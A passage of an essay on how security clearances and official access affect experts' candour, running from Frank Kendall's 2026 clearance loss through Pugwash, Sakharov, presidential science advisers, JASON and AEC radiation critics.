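The case of Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary whose clearance the Pentagon revoked on 7 August 2026, falls between those of Lee and Zaid. Kendall had been speaking about a technical risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon strips security clearance from former Air Force secretary* (2026) reports that he told the *New York Times* he was "surprised to see this plane used outside the U.S." because workers had modified the Qatari jet so quickly for the President's use. The remark is an expert's judgement and contains no obvious secret, but Kendall may have told reporters other things. The month before, according to the Associated Press, the Justice Department had subpoenaed *Times* reporters who wrote about the jet's security, then withdrawn the subpoenas after a judge criticised its legal work.

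The Pentagon did not identify the classified information that it accused Kendall of disclosing. Zaid, now Kendall's lawyer, told Military Times that the department had communicated only through a social media post, although a contractor would normally receive a written statement of reasons and a chance to answer it (*Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026). He is preparing a joint suit for Kendall and others who lost their clearances after January 2025. The government can reply that Kendall, unlike Zaid, lost his clearance for something he personally did, and that *Egan* protects this kind of judgement.

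## Pugwash and private talks between rival states, 1955 to 1991

The manifesto that Oppenheimer declined to sign in 1955 led to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The founders wanted experts to speak frankly to people their governments regarded as enemies, and most of the rules they adopted were about who would hear what was said.

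### The manifesto and the rules

The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) in London that July. Ten others had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. It urged governments to "acknowledge publicly, that their purpose cannot be furthered by a world war", and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Most of the signers were university scientists who had little access to secret information to lose. Another signer, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, had already lost his access when his government dismissed him as head of its atomic energy agency in 1950.

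The meeting took two years to arrange because of organisational and political difficulties, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The organisers had planned to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They accepted an offer from the Canadian-American steel magnate Cyrus Eaton to use his lodge in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists met there in July 1957, including seven from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences*.

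Participants came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). Sessions were closed. British Pugwash (2025) describes them as mainly "off the record", and also as a way to pass information to the highest levels of government. Participants could use what they had heard but were not supposed to say publicly who had said it. At the end the organisers issued a statement that left out controversies and personal opinions. They sent the full proceedings to heads of government but not to the press.

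The public statements were a poor guide to the discussions. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the official statement described a "cordial and constructive atmosphere", but the Soviet delegation told its superiors that arguments with the Americans had dominated the conference from the start. The delegation named the biochemist Paul Doty as one of those who had provoked the arguments, although the ban on attribution kept his name out of the newspapers. Fabian Lüscher found this report in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and describes it in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020).

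### Who paid and who chose

A Continuing Committee chose the topics, the venues and the participants. Its first five members were Russell, the physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat (who had left Los Alamos in 1944), the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn.

Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. He also praised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the American press, and many readers took Eaton's opinions for those of the scientists. Sachse (2020) describes in *Patronage Impossible* how the three American members of the committee broke with him in the autumn of 1960. They announced that he had never had a say in the content of the meetings and would not fund any more of them. They feared for their own reputations at home as well as for that of the conferences.

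During the 1960s the national science academy of the host country usually paid for a conference. The Pugwash Newsletter (1963) reports, for example, that the Council of Yugoslav Academies sponsored that year's meeting in Dubrovnik. The American group had to raise its own travel money from foundations and former participants, and in many years it managed on about $25,000. Donors occasionally set conditions. After the Moscow conference, representatives of the Ford Foundation told the group that a grant would require more "reliable" leaders than Rabinowitch. The group kept him, and the foundation still paid for the next conference, but it later gave its money elsewhere for some years. In 1967, when the press revealed that the CIA had been secretly funding many private organisations, Bernard Feld, the physicist who ran the American group, assured his colleagues that the CIA's front foundations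 had all turned Pugwash down.

### Soviet delegates and their instructions

The Communist Party leadership approved the Soviet delegates. In 1957 it sent three scientists and an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Delegates received written directives before each conference. Those for the second conference, in the spring of 1958, ran to twelve pages. The delegates were to press for a ban on nuclear tests and stress the cancers and genetic damage that fallout could cause, but maintain that civil nuclear installations posed no danger. The previous September, a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The plant made material for bombs, so the accident did not strictly contradict the claim about civil installations, but a delegate who knew of it could not have mentioned it.

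Lüscher's evidence also shows ideas travelling in the other direction. At the same conference, Leo Szilard proposed unofficial talks between small groups of American and Soviet scientists. The chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet delegation, took the proposal to Khrushchev that June. The head of the Soviet atomic programme supported it, and the party leadership approved it within weeks. The first such talks took place after the Moscow conference in 1960.

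In 1959 Topchiev forwarded a paper in which Szilard argued for stable mutual deterrence, which contradicted the official Soviet policy of complete disarmament. Topchiev wrote a scathing summary for the Central Committee and advised against printing the paper in the Soviet press, because the editors would then have to attack Szilard, who was a useful contact. Soviet leaders could therefore read an argument that was kept from the public. Topchiev's own opinion is less clear. Soviet delegates had to show their superiors that they had followed the party line, or they might not be allowed to travel again, so their reports probably exaggerate how combative they were.

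### American suspicion

In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the Pugwash conferences. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the attack, regarded the American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the staff's fifteen conclusions in its newsletter that September. They included charges that the Soviet government approved its delegates, that they had far more political experience than the Americans, and that Khrushchev had received proceedings that a "veil of secrecy" hid from the American public.

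The archives have since confirmed much of this, but the subcommittee had little evidence for it at the time. Paul Rubinson, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse's volume, says that Dodd relied on favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications. The staff also missed the traffic in the other direction, and they did not show that any American had given away a secret or changed an opinion under Soviet influence.

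The leaders of the American group dismissed the report. The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a second analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, in 1964. That December, Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior official for Soviet affairs, made much the same charge to Feld, complaining that a recent conference in Czechoslovakia had endorsed Soviet policies and criticised American ones. Feld replied that any propaganda advantage the Soviets gained was "a small price to pay" for discussions with some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe. This was a reasonable defence of the private sessions, but not of the public statements, which the group could have stopped issuing.

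Several American participants held clearances or advised officials, and the State Department discreetly briefed them before conferences. Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, attended the Moscow conference and reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. In a 1987 letter he called such contacts "very important to me". During Senate hearings on the test ban treaty in 1963, conservatives objected that the Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner, since their country resumed testing in September 1961. But the scientists may have been sincere, because Khrushchev did not tell his bomb designers of the decision to resume testing until July 1961.

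The clearest evidence that an American changed what he said to keep access is a letter Feld wrote to Rabinowitch after the 1965 conference in Venice. Thompson had questioned whether the conferences were useful, and President Johnson had stopped sending them greetings. Feld wrote that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he thought people in Washington were treating the conference as a test. He risked losing only the government's goodwill, not his job or his clearance, but that was enough to make him cautious. His caution did not control what the conference said. Thompson again found its statements too critical of the United States, and Johnson's officials went on ignoring Pugwash.

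Governments also controlled who could travel. NATO countries' restrictions kept East German scientists out of the 1962 conference in London. A French physicist who had planned to speak in the United States in 1958 received his visa too late, a delay he attributed to his pacifism.

### Missile defence, from conference paper to treaty

Pugwash's best-known claim to policy influence concerns missile defence. In January 1964, at a conference in Udaipur, India, two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper arguing that defences against ballistic missiles would make the arms race worse. Ruina had until recently directed the Pentagon agency responsible for missile defence research. He could make the argument without using the agency's results, which he could not disclose.

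Suppose that each side has 200 warheads and that one side builds interceptors able to stop 100 of them. The other side can no longer be sure of retaliating as heavily as before, so it builds 100 more warheads, or adds cheap decoys that the interceptors cannot distinguish from warheads. The defence has then cost a great deal without protecting anyone, and the world has more weapons. In a crisis, the defence might also give each side a reason to strike first, because interceptors that could not stop a full attack might still stop a weakened retaliation.

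Many Soviet participants found this hard to accept, since defending one's own people seemed obviously right. Nikolai Talensky, a retired general who took part in Pugwash, defended anti-missile systems in a Moscow journal that October. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument when he met Johnson in June 1967. The Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Szilard's proposal kept discussing the subject. In June 1968 the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

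The order of events fits the idea that Soviet scientists learned the argument at Pugwash and took it home. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Kraft and colleagues single out as the seminal work on the subject, argues that Pugwash played a significant part in preparing the treaty. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. Their system around Moscow was expensive and not very good, and they feared that the Americans would build a better one. Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had also made the case to Kosygin directly.

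The documents are of limited help in judging Pugwash's influence. According to ISSForum, which publishes historians' reviews, a particularly valuable Soviet source is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. He wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to claim success. American participants tended to remember their own influence fondly, but in 1967 the physicist Richard Garwin, who advised the US government on weapons, thought that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he granted that they had educated some very important people. The privacy of the meetings encouraged candour but made their results hard to trace, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists it among the obstacles to research.

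A case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, is cautious about how much the talks mattered. Replying to a reader, its author suggests that they may have been necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but doubts that they were necessary for the treaty, because ordinary bargaining might have produced it anyway. This seems about right. Pugwash probably helped some Soviet experts understand the argument sooner and gave them evidence that Americans believed it. We don't know whether it changed the government's decision, and at least one Soviet weapons designer had reached the same conclusion without attending the conferences.

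### Andrei Sakharov, inside and outside the weapons programme

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and became one of its leading designers. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic programme, asked him to write about the effects of radioactive carbon from nuclear tests. Sakharov assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk, so a very small dose to everyone alive over thousands of years would cause many deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. He estimated about 10,000 victims per megaton, or half a million for the tests held so far. The article appeared in 1958 with Khrushchev's approval. It was candid, but it also suited the Soviet government, which had just suspended its tests and was calling on the West to do the same.

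Sakharov's advice soon became less welcome. When Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, Sakharov passed him a note objecting that this would help the United States and endanger the test ban talks. Over dinner, Khrushchev rebuked him at length in front of his colleagues and told him to leave politics to the politicians. But Khrushchev did not dismiss him, and the following year the state gave Sakharov his third medal as a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours. Like George Ball in Washington during the Vietnam War, Sakharov could disagree inside the programme and keep his access, but he had little effect on the decision.

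In July 1967 he wrote a secret letter to the party leadership recommending that it accept an American proposal for both countries to stop building missile defences. He enclosed an article on the subject and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper, partly to help American scientists who were arguing against their own government's plans. The leadership refused.

The next spring Sakharov wrote a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, which passed from hand to hand in typescript. A Dutch newspaper printed it in July 1968, and the *New York Times* followed later that month. He warned that nuclear war would be collective suicide, repeated his case against missile defence, and argued that a society without free discussion could not deal with such dangers. Within weeks officials barred him from the weapons laboratory where he had worked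 for eighteen years.

The surviving 1967 letter makes this a better test of how access affects speech than most before-and-after comparisons. It shows that Sakharov, while he still had full access, privately held the same view of missile defence that he published a year later, so a change of mind cannot explain the difference between 1967 and 1968. He lost his access because he had addressed a new audience. The government was not protecting technical secrets, since the essay contained none and Sakharov refused to discuss weapons design for the rest of his life. His political opinions did change after 1968, when he still hoped that the Soviet and Western systems would gradually converge. During the 1970s he became far more critical of his own government and focused more on human rights. Losing his post may have contributed to this, but so did the trials of other dissidents, which he began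 to attend.

For some years the consequences were bearable for Sakharov, who returned to theoretical physics at an institute in Moscow and kept his seat in the Academy of Sciences, with its salary. In August 1973, however, forty academicians signed a letter in *Pravda* condemning his statements to the foreign press. They included Yuli Khariton, his former superior at the weapons laboratory, and Skobeltsyn, who had sat on the first Pugwash committee. When Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government would not let him travel to Oslo, on the grounds that he knew state secrets, although he had done no secret work for seven years. In January 1980, after he had condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the police seized him in Moscow and sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

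The Pugwash rules could do little for someone in his position. An agreement not to quote him didn't help a scientist who wanted to warn his own public, and a scientist whose government wouldn't send him could not attend. The rules did let approved delegates try out ideas that they could not defend in print at home, and the conversations were useful enough for both governments to tolerate the meetings for decades. Skobeltsyn could discuss the dangers of nuclear war with Americans, but he still denounced a colleague for discussing them with American newspapers.

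Sakharov continued to disagree with both sides. In an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983, he wrote that the United States might have to build a new missile, the MX, to make the Soviet Union negotiate seriously. Many of his Western admirers opposed the MX. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986. At an international forum there two months later, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should no longer insist on limits to President Reagan's planned missile defence in space as a condition for cutting nuclear weapons. He thought an attacker could defeat the system cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. That argument was no weaker than it had been in 1967, although he had been out of secret work for more than eighteen years. Two weeks after the forum, Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles. Other advisers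 had recommended the same thing, so it is unclear how much Sakharov's speech mattered.

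## Confidential advisers who disagreed in public, 1957 to the present

American scientists gained direct access to the president a few months after the first Pugwash conference. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and in November President Eisenhower moved an existing panel of scientists into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). James Killian, the president of MIT, chaired it and became Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. Most members were professors who had worked on radar or the atomic bomb during World War II and now advised the government part-time.

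### The bargain and its critics

PSAC's members could see secret information and put their views to the president. In return, the White House expected them to keep their advice private and to accept his decisions quietly. *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974), describes how much influence this arrangement could give members. In 1957 the Army proposed a $6.7 billion defence against ballistic missiles, and Eisenhower turned it down after consulting PSAC. Kennedy attacked that decision during the 1960 campaign, but as president he listened to his science advisers and made the same choice.

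Most of the book is about what happened when presidents stopped listening to their advisers. Primack and von Hippel studied national disputes over issues including missile defence, a supersonic airliner, pesticides, food additives and reactor safety. They found that in every case officials had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that scientists' public activities had affected the outcome more than their confidential advice had. But they chose issues that had already become national debates. Good advice that a president quietly takes rarely leads to a debate, so their cases can't show how often private advice works. Their chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* does describe one success, PSAC's report on the long-term hazards of pesticides, which it presents as the system at its best.

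An adviser who opposes the president in public will probably lose his seat, and a more compliant scientist may replace him. Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma* considers three reasons that advisers commonly gave for staying silent. The first was that an adviser, like a lawyer, owes his client confidentiality. Primack and von Hippel reply that the executive branch is not supposed to be the public's opponent in a lawsuit, and that an adviser's first loyalty is to the country. The second was that the president, whom all the people elect, has the ultimate responsibility for policy. They reply that in a democracy this responsibility lies with individual citizens, and that an adviser's greater knowledge gives him a larger share of it. The third was that one scientist could not beat the government, but the book describes several scientists who did.

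Judge Malcolm Wilkey made a better case for confidentiality in the D.C. Circuit's *Soucie v. David* (1971), a lawsuit over a secret report by a science panel. He wrote that officials must be able to confer "freely and frankly, without fear of disclosure", or the advice they receive will be less honest. This is a good reason to protect what an adviser told the president, but a weaker reason to stop him from discussing the subject, since he can say that an aircraft will be too loud without describing a meeting. In practice, though, people will guess what he told the president, who may then stop inviting him to meetings.

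Primack and von Hippel proposed that advisers should have a duty to speak out when a policy threatens public health and welfare, or when officials impede public debate by suppressing or misrepresenting information. They also explained why an adviser who accepts this duty might keep postponing it. People in a political fight learn how hard it is to achieve anything, and often lower their hopes by a factor of ten. An adviser therefore compares a realistic estimate of what he can achieve now with an inflated one of what he could achieve later. If he thinks that going public has a 10% chance of stopping a bad project, and that silence will preserve a 50% chance of stopping an equally bad one next year, he stays silent. If the true figure for next year is 5%, he has made a mistake, and he'll probably make it again next year. James Thomson had described the same postponement among officials who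 doubted the Vietnam War, but Primack and von Hippel explained how it could happen without cowardice or love of power.

Few advisers went public. Primack and von Hippel found only two cases in which advisers did so on their own initiative, and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, was involved in both. Primack and von Hippel knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded fear, but there are too few examples to tell much about how often this would happen if speaking out were safer.

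### Missile defence in a magazine and in the Senate

In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress were pressing President Johnson to build a missile defence. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, invited every past presidential science adviser and every past or present director of Pentagon research to meet him. All except John Foster, the research director at the time, advised against it. That September McNamara announced a "light" system, later named Sentinel, to stop Chinese missiles. He cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a heavy system against Soviet missiles, but did not mention that everyone except Foster had opposed the light one too.

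Garwin and Hans Bethe answered in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American*, with an argument that required no secret information. A warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where no air slows light objects, so a metal-coated balloon will travel beside it at the same speed and can look the same on radar. Clouds of fine wire can hide both. An attacker can also explode a warhead at high altitude, which strips electrons from the air and blinds the defender's radar for a time. If the defender waits for the air to slow the balloons and expose the warhead, only seconds remain, and each interceptor can protect only a small area. Bethe and Garwin thought that any country able to build long-range missiles, including China, could manage such tricks.

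The article grew out of a talk Bethe and Garwin gave in December 1967. Primack and von Hippel, drawing on Anne Cahn's dissertation, report that Bethe spent the ten days before the talk telephoning defence officials to get it cleared, and that Foster gave up a Saturday of golf to clear it himself. Garwin remembered submitting his text "for comment, not clearance" and receiving advice about which facts on thermonuclear weapons were classified. If Garwin was right, the Pentagon was helping them avoid disclosing secrets illegally, not deciding whether they could publish. Either way, Foster let through an article he disagreed with, whereas in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had burned copies of the same magazine because of a piece by Bethe. The article did not end Garwin's career as an adviser. He had served on PSAC in the early 1960s and rejoined it in 1969.

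In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee called no witnesses who opposed the missile defense system. The Foreign Relations Committee then set up a subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee. In March 1969, Bethe, Killian and other former senior advisers told the subcommittee that even Chinese missiles could get through and that the system might start a new arms race. That month the new president, Richard Nixon, announced a revised version called Safeguard, intended mainly to protect American missile silos. Nearly all of PSAC's members thought it senseless, according to Primack and von Hippel, but the administration asked them to keep this to themselves. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, a member willing to endorse a very limited deployment, and offered him to the Senate as a witness.

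Officials then claimed support they did not have. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told the subcommittee that he had discussed Safeguard with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had led PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Panofsky appeared two days later and explained that the two men had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky thought the decision unwise. The Pentagon also listed PSAC among the experts it had consulted, but admitted under questioning that it had consulted them three days after Nixon announced his decision.

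In 1970 Foster told the senators that an expert committee, which he had filled with both opponents and supporters, had concluded that Safeguard's equipment would "do the job". He would not show them the report. Two of the committee's members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to Gore that the committee had taken no such position, and Gore invited them to testify. Goldberger called the system "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every direction. A month later the Pentagon released the report, in which the experts concluded that a more cost-effective system could be devised to defend the silos and disagreed about whether Safeguard would stop a Chinese attack. The report was far from an endorsement, though Foster could argue that a system can do the job without being cost-effective.

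The hearings gave these advisers a respectable reason to speak. Panofsky, Drell and Goldberger were answering senators' questions and correcting officials who had used their names, not volunteering secret advice to the newspapers. Anyone who punished them would have had to do it publicly, and all three continued to advise the government for years. The Foreign Relations Committee also forced the release of a PSAC panel's report on the safety of underground nuclear tests, after officials had withheld it for a year. But the hearings did not stop Safeguard. The Senate tied in August 1969, and Vice President Agnew's vote let construction begin.

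### Garwin and the supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic airliner. By 1969 the design had more than doubled in weight, which would make its sonic boom stronger. Nixon ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials conducted one, and its environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the boom intolerable. Outside experts led by Garwin conducted the other and wrote, "We recommend the termination of the development contracts." Nixon decided in September 1969 to continue the program, and the White House kept Garwin's report secret.

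Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had privately agreed with critics of the supersonic transport. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later Senator William Proxmire asked him whether his opinion had changed. DuBridge replied that the president had a broader view and had faith that American industry could solve the problems, a faith "which I now share". He also told a congressman, "I am a soldier", according to Primack and von Hippel's chapter *The Supersonic Transport*. Garwin's report had recommended ending the project, but that April DuBridge wrote to another congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report had been "highly critical".

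DuBridge's private letter and public statement contradicted each other within thirteen months, though no new test or design had made the aircraft quieter. He may have sincerely deferred to Nixon on national prestige and jobs, which would explain his support for the decision but not what he wrote about the report. As a full-time official, he also had more reason than a professor who advised part-time to see himself as part of the president's team.

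Garwin took the opposite course while still a member of PSAC. DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, and several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. The aircraft was a civilian project, so he could criticise it without discussing military secrets. He described how the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed the specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. His most quoted claim was that the airliner would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The airliner's figure was 125 decibels, and the limit for new jumbo jets was 108. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times the power.

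Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and called on members of Congress. The House approved money for the aircraft in 1970 by only 176 votes to 172, the Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41, and both houses ended the project in March 1971. Garwin was one of many opponents. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist with no secret information, had campaigned against sonic booms from his home since 1967, and Primack and von Hippel thought he was perhaps the most effective scientist involved. Garwin's government work gave his criticism extra authority, but the case against the aircraft did not depend on it.

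Two citizens sued for his report under the Freedom of Information Act, but a trial judge dismissed the case because he considered the report a presidential document. In April 1971 the D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that the White House Office of Science and Technology was an agency subject to the act, partly because Congress had approved the office in 1962 in the hope of questioning its director, after years in which the president's science adviser had refused to testify. The judges wrote that advice and recommendations might still be exempt, but that facts generally were not unless revealing them would expose the government's deliberations. They sent the case back without ordering release. The White House released the report that August, five months after Congress had voted down the aircraft.

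In January 1973 Nixon abolished both PSAC and the Office of Science and Technology. Many scientists blamed Garwin's testimony and the fight over missile defence, and Nixon certainly had reason to be angry. The testimony seems to have made PSAC easier to discard, but it was probably not enough on its own. Nixon waited almost three years after Garwin testified, and the same reorganisation eliminated the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which had not campaigned against him. He may have wanted to shrink the White House staff and been especially glad to cut the scientists. Congress re-established a White House science office in 1976.

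Garwin kept his clearance and advised the government for decades. If the abolition was a punishment, it fell mostly on colleagues who had kept quiet. The risk of such shared punishment gives members of any advisory committee a reason to restrain a colleague who wants to speak publicly, even if the government never threatens that colleague directly.

### Ellsberg's warning about secret knowledge

On 27 December 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, met Henry Kissinger at a New York hotel. Kissinger was about to become Nixon's national security adviser and to receive clearances above top secret. In *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg recalls warning him how the clearances would affect him. At first he would be exhilarated, and he would feel foolish for having written about subjects without knowing the secret information on them.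 After about two weeks he would start to think that everyone without that information was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how often the secret reports were wrong.

Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would eventually stop listening to outsiders and become "incapable of learning from most people in the world." Whenever an expert without clearances spoke, Kissinger would wonder whether the expert would say the same if he knew the secrets. Ellsberg said this is so tiring that people stop doing it, and stop trying to judge what the expert has said. They also have to conceal what they know, so they start to think mainly about what they want the other person to believe.

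This differs from a chilling effect because it would damage a person's judgement even if nobody threatened their access and they always said what they thought. The evidence is Ellsberg's observations of himself and his colleagues, from an account he wrote more than thirty years later, long after he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A reviewer in The Nation (*Who Will Tell the People?*) admired the memoir but doubted how well Ellsberg understood his relations with other people.

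His own work for Kissinger is a partial test. He drafted a long list of questions about the war for the government to send to several agencies at once, with a short deadline so that they could not easily coordinate their answers. The replies came to more than 500 pages and split into two camps. The Joint Chiefs, the military command in Vietnam and the Saigon embassy were fairly optimistic, while the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the Pentagon's civilian analysts were more pessimistic. About 4.15 million South Vietnamese lived in areas that the communists controlled or contested. The optimists' figures implied that it would take 8.3 years to bring them under government control, and the pessimists' implied 13.4 years, if it happened at all.

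Everyone who answered had access to secrets, so access alone did not produce a common view. The optimists were mostly the people running the war, which suggests that responsibility for a policy affected their judgement more than clearances did. The exercise doesn't show whether either group could learn from people outside the government, but it does show that asking several organisations the same question separately is an easy way to get candour from insiders. None of them can then present its opinion as the only informed one.

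The scientists in the missile defence dispute are harder to explain with Ellsberg's argument. Bethe, Garwin and Drell had held high clearances for years, yet they made their case in terms that any physicist could check. Officials could also stop listening without having secrets, as the airliner's supporters did when they dismissed complaints about sonic booms. Ellsberg probably described a real temptation, but people can resist it, perhaps most easily if they still spend much of the year among colleagues who have no clearances and are happy to tell them they are wrong.

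An outsider's conclusions would not always change if he knew the secrets, though it is sensible to ask whether they would. Learning an interceptor's secret speed could change his estimate of how many warheads it would stop, but a balloon and a warhead would still fall at the same rate in a vacuum.

### JASON and its sponsors

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who hold clearances and spend part of each summer studying problems for government agencies. It began around 1960, and its members choose new members. Garwin, Drell and Goldberger belonged to it.

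JASON's best-known early study was secret. In 1966 its members concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working, and McNamara used their conclusions in a memorandum urging Johnson not to expand it, but the bombing continued. The Pentagon partly adopted another proposal the scientists had endorsed, a barrier of electronic sensors to detect troops moving south, which the military developed into a system for directing attacks. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his advisory posts and told Primack and von Hippel, "I was a dupe." Science for the People, a group of antiwar scientists, interviewed JASON members in 1972 and charged that the sensor project had allowed the United States to go on devastating Indochina with fewer American casualties. JASON's members thus had reason to fear critics on campus as well as their sponsors in Washington.

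In 2002, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office that managed JASON's funding, wanted the group to accept new members DARPA had selected. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the relationship. After protests, including a letter from Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, a more senior Pentagon research office took over the contract, and JASON continued to choose its own members.

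The Pentagon let that arrangement lapse in March 2019. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded*, the Pentagon cited changed requirements, and news reports described the move as a way to save money. The lapse is weaker evidence of political pressure than DARPA's demand in 2002. The cancellation became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). Cooper was questioning the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons. The NNSA was trying to commission two JASON studies of its own, which Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) described as now "in limbo". Several agencies depended on the one Pentagon contract for access to JASON.

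Sixteen days after the hearing, the NNSA announced that it would pay for a temporary replacement until the end of January 2020 (Defense News, *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group*, 2019). In June it awarded $5 million for three studies (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). Meanwhile, in a letter published by FAS, 28 members of Congress asked the acting defence secretary for a permanent solution and warned that other agencies would lose good advice too. That December, Congress used its annual defence act to require the Pentagon to seek a new contract with JASON. The group was still working for more than one agency in the 2020s, and the National Science Foundation published JASON's report on research security in 2024.

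Tenure let JASON's members refuse DARPA in 2002 without risking their main income. PSAC's professors also had tenure, but their committee disappeared in a day because it had a single client. JASON survived both crises because another office wanted its work and could pay for it. Congress's contribution is harder to measure. The NNSA already needed the studies and might have rescued the group without any hearing, but Cooper's question made the cancellation public while there was still time to reverse it, and the later law made it harder for the Pentagon to drop the group again.

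JASON has also tested its sponsors' patience less than Garwin tested Nixon's. The group writes for the agencies that pay it, and those agencies decide whether to publish its unclassified reports. Members who publicly opposed a policy, as Garwin and Drell did, spoke as individuals.

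## Reactor and weapons laboratory experts who disputed their employers, 1969 to 1992

Scientists at government laboratories risked more by criticising their employer than the presidential advisers who testified against missile defence, who had universities and companies to go back to. The laboratory scientists' employer paid their salaries, assigned their staff and often controlled the data.

### Gofman and Tamplin on radiation

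Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1963 the AEC started a programme on the health effects of fallout at its weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, which the University of California ran under contract. The programme's director was John Gofman, a chemist and physician who had studied under the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of its groups.

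In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass blamed fallout for an enormous number of infant deaths. Tamplin checked the claim and concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold, but that fallout could still have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. Walker's history *Containing the Atom* (1992) describes how John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology division, welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but wanted Tamplin to move his own estimate to a technical journal. Totter thought the estimate was wrong and worried that it would alarm the public. Tamplin refused, and the AEC did not stop him from publishing.

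That October, Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed the population an average exposure of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). They started with cancer rates among people who had received high doses, assumed that harm is proportional to dose, and calculated that exposing every American to the permitted amount would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that level.

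AEC scientists answered that a dose spread over years probably does less harm than the same dose received at once, and that the whole country could not possibly receive the maximum permitted dose. One commissioner estimated that all the plants operating, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. Both figures could be right, because Gofman and Tamplin based theirs on the dose the rules permitted, while the commissioner used the amount the plants were expected to release.

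Meanwhile, the AEC's regulatory staff privately proposed a deeper cut in the limits than Gofman and Tamplin wanted. The commissioners approved the proposal, but the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC made them drop it early in 1970. People who watched the AEC rebut its two critics could not know that its own regulators also wanted stricter limits.

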